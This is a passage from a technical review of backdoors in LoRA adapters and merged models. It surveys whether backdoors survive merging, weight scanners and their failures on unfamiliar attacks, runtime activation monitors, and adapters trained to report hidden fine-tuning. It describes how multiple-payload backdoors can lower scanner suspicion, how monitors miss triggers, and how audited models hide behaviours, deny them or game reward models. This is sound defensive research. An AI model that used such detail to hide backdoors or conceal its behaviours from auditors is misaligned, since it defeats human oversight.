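Whether a backdoor survives merging depends on more than its coefficient. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, averaged six image classifiers for different tasks, two of which contained backdoors. Each classifier had a coefficient of one sixth, not much above the one tenth that eliminated Pawlak and colleagues' fixed trigger. The two backdoors still worked 93% of the time on their own tasks, down from 99% before merging.

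The triggers probably explain much of the difference. On these two tasks, Yang and colleagues' triggers already sent 42% and 24% of images to the chosen label in classifiers with no planted backdoor, so a small remaining update could be enough to make the backdoor work.

Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the other models in the merge. Pawlak and colleagues merged a backdoored classifier with nine clean ones trained on the same task, so each clean classifier pushed the merged model toward the correct label. A satellite-image classifier would not do this for house numbers, because it was never trained on their labels. Pawlak and colleagues consider merging within one task the harder test for a backdoor.

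These results suggest that an adapter's backdoor is most likely to fade when the adapter's merging coefficient is small, the payload is only slightly more likely than the normal output, and the other merged updates make the payload less likely. A behavior that the base model already tends toward can survive with a smaller contribution from the adapter. A backdoor that switches to French should therefore survive more easily than one that recites a random eight-digit number, but none of these experiments compares the two.

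### Triggers that spread to other tasks

A trigger can also affect more tasks after merging than its designer targeted. Yang and colleagues tested a house-number classifier that was clean before merging. The classifier on its own gave triggered images the chosen label 36% of the time, and this rose to 73% after simple averaging with the other five. A count of hidden behaviors by task would therefore go up by one, although nobody planted a behavior in this task.

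Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *From Parameters to Feature Space* when they merged six image classifiers. They measured how often a trigger changed a prediction on the five tasks it did not target. With full fine-tuning, the average rose from 56% in the separate classifiers to 70% after merging, and with LoRA from 40% to 59%. This measure counts any change of label, not just a switch to the planted label. The merged models were also less accurate, and their less certain predictions may have been easier to change.

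### Components that are unsafe only together

Two components that each pass a safety test can still be unsafe when combined. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that modified language models that mostly refused harmful requests on their own could produce a merged model that complied with most of them. However, in both Llama families tested, one modified model already complied with about a quarter of the harmful requests before merging, compared with 1–3% before it was modified.

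Testing therefore has to include the finished merge, with the coefficients users will run. Adding an adapter or changing a coefficient calls for a new test, even if every component has passed before. Testing the components is still useful, because a backdoor too weak to appear at a coefficient of 0.1 may come back when someone raises the coefficient. Pawlak and colleagues found that attack success rose sharply as they increased the strength of a backdoor vector, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

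### Defenses and what they cost

Merging can be a defense against backdoors. Tong and colleagues compared it with further training on clean data, which cut the backdoor's success rate in the poisoned grader from 93.8% to 6.3% but also lowered the grader's agreement with GPT-4o-mini from 45% to 35%. Merging removed the backdoor and raised agreement to 54%. They tested only one kind of model and trigger, and a backdoor designed to survive merging might have done so.

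A defender who already knows the trigger can train an adapter to respond normally to it. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack!*, merging such an adapter with the poisoned math adapter lowered mentions of Amazon from 92.5% to 75% without reducing math performance. Doubling the defensive adapter's training data weakened the backdoor further but did not eliminate it.

Yang and colleagues' defense works without knowing the trigger. It searches for a small input change that disrupts the merged model, uses this as a stand-in for the trigger, and learns which weights are most sensitive to that change. It then resets those weights, and others over which the tasks conflict, to their base values. The remaining weight changes make up what they call a safety-aware subspace.

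They compared it with the strongest merging method in their tests, which handles conflicts between tasks but does not account for backdoors. With two backdoored models among six, attack success on the affected tasks fell from 70.8% to 64.5%. With four, it fell from 44.5% to 34.0%. Average accuracy dropped by less than one point in both cases. However, with two backdoored models, accuracy at recognizing cars fell from 75.0% to 69.3%.

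These success rates include images that a clean model would also mislabel. In separate clean classifiers, the same triggers produced the chosen label 33% of the time on the first set of tasks and 22% on the second. The defense removed about a sixth of the excess over these rates with two backdoored models and almost half with four.

Pawlak and colleagues instead subtract a backdoor vector that the defender makes with a simple trigger, such as a white square. This can work against an unknown backdoor because different backdoors change some of the same weights. In their tests, the subtraction lowered the 27.3% success rate to between 17% and 21%, and the 84.0% rate to between 65% and 67%, while accuracy fell by less than half a point. But the strongest combined backdoor still worked more than 99.8% of the time on ImageNet-100.

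Zhu and colleagues tested subtraction on six different tasks, where it reduced performance much more. They argue that it removes weights that the tasks need along with those that carry the backdoor. Their own method looks for disruptive changes in the classifier's internal features. It uses 10,000 ordinary images to train an extra model to give the right label despite those changes, then merges that model with the suspect one. The table also includes PAM, an existing defense that trains a model to tolerate small changes to its weights.

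| Defense | Full fine-tuning: attack success / average accuracy | LoRA: attack success / average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% / 63.6% | 86.1% / 58.4% |
| Subtracting a backdoor vector | 64.2% / 42.9% | 8.6% / 38.8% |
| PAM | 4.4% / 46.7% | 3.1% / 52.2% |
| Feature-space method | 0.5% / 58.7% | 3.8% / 54.5% |

The feature-space method is clearly better against the fully fine-tuned backdoor. PAM removed slightly more of the LoRA backdoor than the feature-space method did, and its accuracy was only about two points lower. Some of the protection may also come from dilution, because merging in the extra model reduces the coefficient on everything else.

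With full fine-tuning, the feature-space method lowered accuracy by about five points on average, but most of the loss came from two tasks. Accuracy dropped from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs, while the other four tasks lost at most three points each. Zhu and colleagues also designed a backdoor specifically to evade the method, but the method still reduced attack success from nearly 100% to 2.4%.

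The subspace, subtraction and feature-space results all come from image classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A language model's hidden behavior can be a change of tone or a recommendation buried in a long answer, and these experiments do not show whether the same defenses would remove it.

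## Detection experiments that read only the adapter's weights

A weight scanner checks an adapter for backdoors by reading its weights, without running the model. This avoids the need to guess the trigger and makes it possible to check thousands of files quickly. Several scanners have separated clean and poisoned adapters almost perfectly when the base model, attack and training method were like those used to develop the scanner. They are much less reliable when any of these changes, and nobody seems to have tested how the number of backdoors in an adapter affects detection.

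### The shape of an update

We can write any weight difference ΔW as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular input directions and u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular output directions, all of length 1. The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values, and each gives the strength of its piece. An input of length 1 along v₁ produces an output of length σ₁ along u₁. A rank-16 update has at most 16 singular values above zero.

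Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, hypothesize that a backdoor makes one piece of the adapter's update much stronger than the rest. Poisoned examples all teach the same simple mapping from a trigger to a response, so they should push the weights in similar directions. An ordinary task, such as following varied instructions, requires many different adjustments, which should spread the update more evenly. The hypothesis is plausible because, algebraically, a backdoor with one payload needs only rank 1.

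Two measures capture the idea. Concentration is the largest singular value's share of the total, and spectral entropy measures how evenly the total is spread:

C = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_r)

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_r ln p_r), where p_i = σ_i / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_r)

| Singular values | Concentration | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

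In the peaked case, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.94. In the flat case, every share is 0.25, so the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, the highest possible for four values. If the hypothesis is right, poisoned adapters should have higher concentration and lower entropy than clean ones.

### Near-perfect results on familiar adapters

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to find whatever distinguishes poisoned adapters from clean ones, instead of choosing a measure in advance. Their scanner multiplies out BA for the attention query and value matrices in every layer and stacks the results. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or just over a billion numbers. A convolutional layer compresses them, and a small classifier then labels the adapter as poisoned or clean.

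To train and test the scanner, Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a library of 13,300 adapters, of which 7,400 contain backdoors. Most of them adapt only the query and value matrices, at rank 256, far above the rank 16 of many shared adapters. Some backdoors make the model give a fixed label to movie reviews or news articles that contain a trigger, which can be a rare word, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure or a biblical style. Others make the model insult the user or produce toxic text when their trigger appears.

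PEFTGuard correctly classified 98.3% to 100% of test adapters for each of 11 combinations of dataset and attack on Llama-2-7B. It did equally well on six other language models, with a separate classifier for each. Training a classifier on 100 adapters was enough to reach 97% accuracy. However, most test sets had only about 50 clean adapters, and a scanner that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

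Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduced each adapter to 20 numbers, five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in layer 21. The statistics were the largest singular value, the concentration, the entropy, the Frobenius norm, which measures the update's overall size, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. They calibrated the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Separate detectors for three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, distinguished clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on held-out tests.

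An earlier version of this detector added the four attention updates together before computing the five statistics. It classified 97 of 100 test adapters correctly, with one false alarm among the 50 clean ones. The worked example for that version lists figures that no matrix could have. A largest singular value of 8.5 and a concentration of 0.92 imply that the singular values sum to about 9.2, but the example gives a Frobenius norm of 12.3, and the norm can't exceed that sum. The mistake may affect only the example.

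*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) keeps more detail than the 20-number detector but much less than PEFTGuard. It splits the query update, the value update and their sum each into one block per attention head. It describes each block with 16 numbers, including the eight largest singular values, the entropy and the concentration. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 49,152 numbers, about one for every 22,000 that PEFTGuard reads. A logistic regression then scores the adapter using a weighted sum of these numbers.

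Pitzalis and colleagues trained one Z-PEFT detector on adapters spanning many PADBench datasets, attacks, ranks and training methods. On new adapters of the same kinds, its AUROC was 0.9986. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

### Evidence for and against concentration

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found some direct support for the hypothesis. Many of their backdoors produce a payload word such as "HACKED". They took the strongest output direction of the update to one attention matrix, worked out which tokens it makes more likely, and recorded the payload word's position among the top 20, or 21 if it was absent. The average position was 21.0 in clean adapters, 20.4 when 1% of the training examples were poisoned, 9.6 at 3% and 4.8 at 5%. The strongest direction can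 therefore reveal the payload when enough examples are poisoned, but it seldom does at 1%. A backdoor that changes tone or language might also have no single word to look for.

Lelle tested concentration and other statistics on adapters whose trigger cites an internet standard. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the concentration measures had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, and Lelle concludes that the data decisively reject the hypothesis.

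The average entropy of the MLP updates separated poisoned adapters from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.917, and it was lower in the poisoned adapters, as hypothesized. A measure based on the updates' size worked better than this measure of their shape. Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of each update by √(d_in × d_out), which gives the typical size of one entry, and took the standard deviation across all 196 adapted matrices. This number perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, and it takes less than a second to compute on an ordinary processor.

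The MLP updates were about 2 to 3% larger in the poisoned adapters, while the attention updates were only 0.4 to 1.4% larger. All three scanners described earlier read only attention matrices, so they may be measuring the weaker trace. They could not scan an adapter that changes only the MLP, like the ones that Pletenev and colleagues trained to store facts.

### Unfamiliar attacks

Sun and colleagues also trained PEFTGuard on news classifiers with one kind of trigger and tested it on the other three kinds. Accuracy was below 65% in 11 of the 12 combinations and exactly 50% in six, the same as calling every adapter clean. The AUROCs were better, from 0.66 to 0.99. PEFTGuard therefore often scored poisoned adapters higher than clean ones but used the wrong threshold to separate them. A defender facing an unknown attack has no poisoned examples to use in correcting that threshold.

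Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on three attacks together, added an objective that groups adapters of the same class, and averaged the weights of three classifiers. With these changes, accuracy on the fourth attack rose to between 90% and 95%.

Pitzalis and colleagues ran similar tests on the same library. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Scanner | Trained on one attack, tested on another | Trained on three attacks, tested on the fourth |
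|---|---|---|
| Z-PEFT | 0.872 | 0.943 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.815 | 0.840 |
| Five-number detector | 0.479 | 0.468 |

The second column may overstate Z-PEFT's lead, because Pitzalis and colleagues limited PEFTGuard's training to 24 hours, enough for almost three passes through the data, and did not use the improved training. With that training, Sun and colleagues had reported AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 on the same four attacks, averaging 0.96. Z-PEFT trains much faster, though, in about half an hour.

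The five-number detector in the table is the earlier version from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, not the 20-number version. Its AUROCs ranged from about 0.37 to 0.64 and were no better when the training and test attacks matched (0.45 when both used rare words, for example). The detector therefore failed on these adapters even when it did not have to transfer between attacks.

The two collections of adapters differ in several ways that could explain this. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues developed the detector on rank-16 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter model, while the PADBench adapters in this test have rank 256 and are for a 7-billion-parameter model. The original detector combined four attention matrices, but the PADBench adapters change only two of them. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also seem to have trained adapters that modify a single layer, which is the layer the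 detector reads. When they moved the adapter from layer 21 to layer 9, a combined measure of how well clean and poisoned cases separate fell from 0.79 to 0.07. In an adapter that modifies all 32 layers, the trace of a backdoor could be in any of them.

The 20-number detector keeps the four matrices separate, so it might do better on PADBench, but Pitzalis and colleagues did not include it in their tests. Its perfect results so far do not contradict the five-number detector's failure.

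Training on more kinds of adapters did not solve the problem of unfamiliar attacks. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on a broad mixture that left out one attack, a rare word that triggers toxic text, its AUROC on that attack was only 0.64. A broad mixture can also worsen detection of a backdoor it includes. On rank-256 adapters with another toxic-text backdoor, Z-PEFT's AUROC was 0.9999 after training only on the same backdoor at other ranks, but 0.887 after training on the broad mixture, which also included that backdoor at other ranks.

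### A different model, rank or seed

Lelle repeated the size measurements on two other base models, with the same data and trigger. The table gives AUROCs for two of the 19 statistics in the study.

| Base model | Clean / poisoned adapters | Variation in size across matrices | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 / 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 / 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 / 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

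At 7 billion parameters, none of the 19 statistics had an AUROC above 0.70. The best one detected nine of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that produced no false positives. The backdoors worked at least as well as at 1.5 billion parameters, so a weaker attack does not explain the loss of the weight signal.

At 7 billion parameters, most of the variation in the statistic came from the random seed. Across clean and poisoned adapters, it ranged from 5.73 to 6.00 (in units of 10⁻⁵) with one seed and from 6.14 to 6.38 with another. Poisoning raised the average by only 0.05, about a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four standard deviations at 1.5 billion parameters. Lelle suggests that the larger model needs smaller updates because it already represents the task better.

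More clean adapters would make the threshold more reliable, but they could not separate overlapping ranges. Comparing each suspect adapter with a clean one trained from the same seed might cancel much of the variation, but someone who downloads an adapter usually knows neither the seed nor the training data, so this would be hard to do outside an experiment.

The perfect score on Llama is weaker evidence than the one on the smaller Qwen model. With three clean adapters and three poisoned ones, a statistic unrelated to poisoning has a one in ten chance of separating the groups perfectly, in one direction or the other. Lelle computed 19 statistics, many closely related, so a few perfect scores could arise by chance.

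Thresholds also depend on rank. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Lelle's size statistic separated clean from poisoned adapters at ranks 8, 16 and 32, but its typical values differed a lot between ranks. The threshold for rank 16 would pass every adapter at rank 8 and flag every adapter at rank 32, including the clean ones. This problem is easier to fix than variation between seeds, because a defender can read the rank from the adapter's file and use a threshold calibrated for that rank.

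The trained scanners generalized better across ranks. PEFTGuard, trained only on rank-256 adapters, classified at least 96% correctly at each of the other ranks tested, from 8 to 2,048. Z-PEFT's AUROC was at least 0.96 when Pitzalis and colleagues held out one rank at a time. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues first argued that rank 32 would help a backdoor blend in with ordinary changes, but in later tests they found only modest differences between ranks 8, 16 and 32.

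Changing the training method can harm detection more. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. PEFTGuard, trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, had an AUROC of 0.000 on AdaLoRA adapters, meaning that it ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one. Z-PEFT, trained on LoRA and three other variants, had an AUROC of 0.263. Both scanners were almost perfect on AdaLoRA adapters once their training data included some. They had evidently learned differences between clean and poisoned adapters that reverse when the training method changes.

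Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues summarized 2,104 adapters with their five statistics and found that adapters for the same model family, whether clean or poisoned, resembled one another much more than they resembled adapters for other families. They conclude that poisoned adapters do not form a single cluster across families and are only shifted relative to clean adapters for the same family. A defender therefore needs a labeled collection of adapters for each family.

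### What the scanners respond to

A scanner can flag an adapter trained on poisoned data even if the backdoor doesn't work. The AdaLoRA adapters in PADBench carried out their payload only 11% of the time, yet PEFTGuard identified all of them after training on similar adapters. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Lelle's adapter trained with ten poisoned examples had no working backdoor, but its size statistic was well above the range for clean adapters. It was also higher than the average for adapters trained with 15 or 20 poisoned examples, whose backdoors partly worked.

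This can be an advantage, since someone deciding whether to trust an adapter would want to know if its publisher had tried to poison it. But it means a high score does not measure how strong the backdoor is. Lelle's poisoned examples are exceptions to the rest of the data. Fitting exceptions of any kind may require a larger update, so an unpoisoned dataset with some wrong labels might produce a similar trace. Lelle did not test this.

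Of these scanners, only PEFTGuard has been tested against attackers who adapt to it. In those tests, hiding an adapter usually weakened the adapter's backdoor but did not always disable it.

### More backdoors in one adapter

Most of the poisoned adapters in these experiments had a single trigger and a single payload. The rare-word attack in PADBench comes closest to testing several triggers. Each poisoned example contains a word chosen at random from a set of five, and all five words lead to the same label. PEFTGuard detected all of these adapters in its test sets, compared with 98.3% and 99.3% accuracy for fixed-sentence triggers on the same two tasks. The gap is one or two adapters in a hundred, and the attacks also differ in using words rather than sentences as triggers. None of these studies compares adapters with different numbers of payloads.

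The algebra suggests that the effect of adding backdoors depends on whether they share a payload. Suppose an ordinary update has 12 singular values of 1, and a backdoor of strength 4 uses its own input and output directions, perpendicular to the rest. The backdoor then adds a thirteenth singular value, equal to 4. Four such triggers with separate payloads add four singular values of 4. If the four triggers share one payload, they add only one singular value, equal to 4 × √4 = 8, because the strengths of perpendicular input directions combine by the Pythagorean theorem.

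| Update | Singular values | Concentration | Entropy | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | twelve 1s | 0.08 | 2.48 | 3.5 |
| One backdoor | one 4, twelve 1s | 0.25 | 2.43 | 5.3 |
| Four triggers, one payload | one 8, twelve 1s | 0.40 | 2.16 | 8.7 |
| Four triggers, four payloads | four 4s, twelve 1s | 0.14 | 2.54 | 8.7 |

Adding triggers for the same payload makes the update look more suspicious on every measure. With separate payloads, the concentration falls back toward the clean update's, and the entropy is higher than the clean update's. A scanner that flags low entropy would therefore rate the adapter with four separate backdoors as safer than the clean adapter. The Frobenius norm still rises, so a scanner that measures the update's size would be more likely to detect the backdoors.

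Real backdoors will not follow this example exactly, because their directions can overlap with each other and with the main task, and some payloads need less strength than others. Lelle also found size to be an unreliable measure at 7 billion parameters. More backdoors might push the size beyond the variation between seeds, but this is a guess. Training adapters like Lelle's with two, four and eight payloads would test it and take little compute.

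### Unusual but legitimate adapters

False alarms are most likely when a clean adapter differs from the clean adapters used to develop the scanner. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used a fairly wide range of clean adapters, trained on eight datasets that include instructions, math problems and code. In PADBench, the clean adapters are mostly trained on the same few tasks as the poisoned ones. Lelle trained all the clean adapters on one task for 200 steps each.

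None of these tests deliberately includes clean adapters with very large updates. Training for much longer or storing thousands of new facts could give a clean adapter a large Frobenius norm. A scanner that measures size would also need to allow for merged adapters, which can be larger than their components.

Harmless adapters can also have concentrated updates. Some of the rank-64 adapters that Wang and colleagues studied had no backdoor but added almost the same direction at every token. An adapter that only shortens answers or changes their format might look similar, in which case a scanner that tests for concentration could flag it even though its purpose is harmless and openly stated.

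Even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate would flag many clean adapters if it checked a whole public hub. In its original test, the five-number detector caught 96% of the poisoned adapters and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. If one in a thousand adapters were poisoned, scanning 100,000 at those rates would catch 96 of the 100 poisoned ones and flag about 2,000 clean ones. Someone would then have to examine the flagged adapters in another way, most likely by running them.

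## Detection and repair experiments that run the adapted model

Running an adapted model lets a defender observe behavior that a weight scanner can only infer. The defender can try likely triggers, monitor the model's activations, or train the model to describe its own fine-tuning. Some of these methods check an adapter before deployment, and others screen every input during use. Most test adapters contained only one hidden behavior, so the evidence on finding a first behavior is much better than the evidence on finding the rest.

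### Trying likely triggers

Lelle's behavioral detector uses the accidental triggers that are created when one is planted. It puts each of 21 phrases in front of malicious test prompts and records how often the adapted classifier labels the result "benign". It then computes the mean of these rates, which is high when many phrases work, and the difference between the highest rate and the mean, which is high when one phrase works much better than the rest.

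For a clean adapter, the gap was 0.02 and the mean was almost zero. An adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples had a gap of 0.44 and a mean of 0.09. With 25 poisoned examples, more phrases triggered the backdoor, and the gap rose to 0.70 and the mean to 0.30.

Lelle set the detector's thresholds using four clean and 30 poisoned adapters, then removed phrases that resembled the trigger, which was a citation of an internet standard (RFC).

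| Phrases tried | AUROC, gap / mean | Poisoned adapters caught without false alarms, gap / mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the trigger | 1.000 / 1.000 | 30 / 30 |
| 20, without the exact trigger | 1.000 / 1.000 | 30 / 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citations | 0.908 / 0.925 | 25 / 26 |

A defender doesn't need the exact trigger, only something close to it. When the test prompts contained no RFC citations, the detector missed only adapters trained with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, whose backdoors were unreliable. It still caught the stronger backdoors because they responded weakly to citations from other standards bodies. One such phrase activated the backdoor 35 to 38% of the time. The detector raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only four clean adapters, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 50%.

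The same thresholds also worked on other base models, where the weight statistics had needed recalibration or had failed. The thresholds correctly classified one clean and six poisoned adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B, and one clean and three poisoned adapters for Llama 3.2 1B.

Lelle's longer trigger, which claims an administrator's authorization, was much harder to find because unrelated phrases almost never activated its backdoor. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the gaps for three poisoned adapters were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean adapter had a gap of 0.029. The clean adapter's gap was above the earlier thresholds, so it would have caused a false alarm. The mean did better: it caught two of the three poisoned adapters, and the third was at the threshold.

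A defender could search for a trigger instead of guessing it. In a small test, Lelle started from 64 random six-token prefixes and repeatedly changed single tokens to make the "benign" label more likely. The results perfectly separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. The test may have been harder than Lelle suggests. Lelle calls it easy because the backdoors were at full strength, but the poisoned adapters had only 15 poisoned examples each in their training data, and such adapters had let through just 31% of malicious prompts on average. Six adapters are too few to establish how well the search works.

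If an adapter has two triggers, the detector can reveal both only if it tries a phrase close to each. Even then, its summary numbers don't show how many triggers there are. If one of 20 phrases always works and the others never do, the gap is 0.95 and the mean is 0.05. If two always work, the gap is 0.90 and the mean is 0.10, whether the phrases belong to two separate backdoors or to one broad one. A defender would have to examine the individual phrases to distinguish these cases.

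Lelle planted the two triggers in separate adapters, so no test involved an adapter with both. The detector counts only malicious prompts labeled "benign", so it would miss a second backdoor that made the classifier reject harmless prompts, even if the defender tried its trigger.

### Monitoring activations during use

A monitor can instead try to detect the trigger when someone uses it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) split the weight difference into rank-1 pieces, as some weight scanners do. In each layer, they take the output directions of the 20 strongest pieces from the last attention matrix and the 20 strongest from the last MLP matrix. They then run ordinary conversations through the model and record the lowest and highest cosine between its activations and each direction. The monitor flags a later input if any of its cosines falls outside the range recorded for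 that direction.

False alarms become less likely as the number of ordinary conversations grows. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low in a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, which is 4.4% for 1,000 directions and 45,000 conversations. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because the same unusual conversations set new highs or lows in many directions at once.

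Zhong and Raghunathan tested five backdoored adapters for Llama-2-7B, each trained to make the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

| Trigger | Flagged after the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invented word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| Three words, all required | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| A phrase giving the current year | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
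| A phrase naming a topic | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Any one of three words | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |

The second and last adapters use the same three words. Two of the words are common in the ordinary conversations, and Zhong and Raghunathan believe this made them harder to detect on their own. When they trained another adapter with three invented words, the monitor flagged 52.5% of prompts before the answer and 69.7% by the end of it, so common words explain only part of the problem. Their summary of the backdoor tests reports detection rates of 93 to 100% across nine setups, which leaves out the 66.7% result.

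Both final figures are close to two thirds, as they would be if the monitor caught two of the three triggers and missed the other. Zhong and Raghunathan don't give results by trigger, so this is only a possibility. If it is true, a defender could believe the monitor works while one trigger always gets through.

Backdoors in fully fine-tuned models with two triggers were easier to detect. The monitor caught every triggered prompt in all nine versions saved late in training, after the backdoors had fully developed. In six earlier versions, it caught between 65% and 100% of triggered prompts by the end of the answer. With only one trigger, it caught all of them even in the early versions. Additional triggers can therefore make detection harder, although by the algebra, triggers with a shared payload should produce one strong output direction.

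The monitor could also miss a second backdoor, because after flagging an input it widens the normal range to include that input. The first trigger could then pass if reused, and so could another trigger that moves the activations a similar distance in the same direction. Widening the range only after a person has judged the input harmless would avoid this.

Checking many directions helps the monitor find signals that checking only the strongest would miss. In one model that Zhong and Raghunathan examined closely, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

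Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, monitor the other end of the adapter, the r numbers that matrix A produces for each token. A trigger should make these numbers unusually large at a few tokens, because A has to pick it out from the rest of the text. If M is the largest size of these numbers at any token in the prompt and m is the average size, the spike score is

s = M log(1 + M/m)

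With M = 3 and m = 1, the score is about 4.2. If every token has size 3, M and m are both 3 and the score is 2.1, so an isolated spike scores higher than generally large activations.

LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts and then monitors only the 5% of adapted matrices whose scores varied least. For each new prompt, it puts these matrices' scores on a common scale, averages them, and rejects the prompt if the average is above a threshold. It caught 98.5% of triggered prompts this way, compared with 81.2% when it monitored all the matrices and 54.9% when it monitored a random 5%.

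The main test covered 75 backdoored adapters on five base models, with payloads that made the model answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or add negative remarks. LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of 12,475 triggered prompts. It also wrongly rejected 3.4% of the same number of clean prompts, although Obidov and colleagues had chosen a threshold that normally distributed scores would exceed only about 0.1% of the time. Forty prompts may be too few to set such a strict threshold. All 75 adapters had backdoors, so the false-alarm rate might differ for a clean adapter.

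A fifth of the triggered prompts (2,495) were for adapters with several triggers. Obidov and colleagues don't report results for these separately, but LoRAScan missed 188 triggered prompts in total, so it caught at least 92% of the prompts for multi-trigger adapters. For each combination of model and payload, it also missed fewer prompts than it would have by overlooking one trigger completely, assuming three equally common triggers per adapter. This is better evidence on multiple triggers than the *Watch the Weights* results, but the triggers in each adapter share one payload.

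The payload can greatly affect how well other monitors work. Obidov and colleagues also tested ConfGuard, an existing monitor that looks for long runs of very confident output. It caught every triggered prompt when the payload was a refusal, but at most 21% when it was a negative remark. If one adapter had both backdoors, ConfGuard would probably find the refusals and miss most of the negative remarks.

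LoRAScan and the *Watch the Weights* monitor check one input at a time. They can block a trigger without prior knowledge of it, but they don't list or rank the adapter's other backdoors, so a trigger that nobody has used yet remains undetected.

### Training a model to describe its fine-tuning

A defender can also train a second adapter that makes the model report what the first one taught it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call this Diff Interpretation Tuning. They built 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which makes a model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, when a message begins with a certain three-digit code. They then used 4,660 of these to train one rank-16 reporting adapter. With both the topic adapter and the reporting adapter loaded, the model was trained to answer "What topic were you trained on?" with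 the hidden topic.

Goel and colleagues tested the reporting adapter on the other 100. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the hidden topic. On Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the reporting adapter and 1.21 for the same question without it. Guessing the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The reporting adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, and it could describe adapters of higher rank than those it was trained on.

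When Goel and colleagues trained the reporting adapter to name the trigger code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 codes right on any of five models. They suggest that producing a trigger is harder than recognizing one, much as a program can check a password against a stored hash without recovering the password. If so, a defender might learn that an adapter has a hidden behavior involving basketball without learning the code that triggers it.

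A reporting adapter can also miss a whole category of behavior. Goel and colleagues trained another reporting adapter to summarize the news events that adapters had learned about. On Qwen3-4B, this news reporter scored 4.22 on news but only 1.22 on hidden topics, and the topic reporter scored 1.25 on news. Each tested adapter had only one behavior to report, so these tests don't show what would happen with two. The question is also worded for a single topic, which might lead the model to report only one.

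In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the reports more general. They used about 600 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B, including models with backdoors, odd habits and harmful roles. They trained the reporting adapter to describe these behaviors, then trained it further to prefer accurate reports over invented ones.

The reporting adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each hide one of 14 concerning behaviors and have been trained to deny it. An investigating agent could question the model and use the adapter, then submit ten ranked guesses. At least one guess was correct 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. A correct tenth guess counts as much toward this score as a correct first one.

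The most relevant test used a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, which is a system that scores answers during training. Shenoy and colleagues asked the model 100 general questions with the reporting adapter loaded, and it described 16 of its 52 related behaviors, compared with two without the adapter. The adapter had learned to describe only one behavior per model, so this result shows that it can describe more than one. But the model didn't describe the other 36, and it never stated the goal connecting all 52, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

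A defender who found 16 behaviors couldn't tell from the reports that 36 remained. More questions might reveal some of them, but Shenoy and colleagues don't report whether new behaviors were still appearing near the hundredth question. They also don't say whether the 16 were the strongest, the most common or the easiest to put into words.

In another test, nine models answered harmful requests written in a cipher but behaved normally with plain text. Shenoy and colleagues had a program list the five behaviors in the reports that were most likely to be real. In 57.8% of cases, the list included the willingness to answer harmful requests. Because the program ranked behaviors by likelihood, a dangerous behavior that appeared in few reports could fall below a common but harmless one. The cipher never appeared in the reports, which fits Goel and colleagues' finding that payloads are easier to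 report than triggers.

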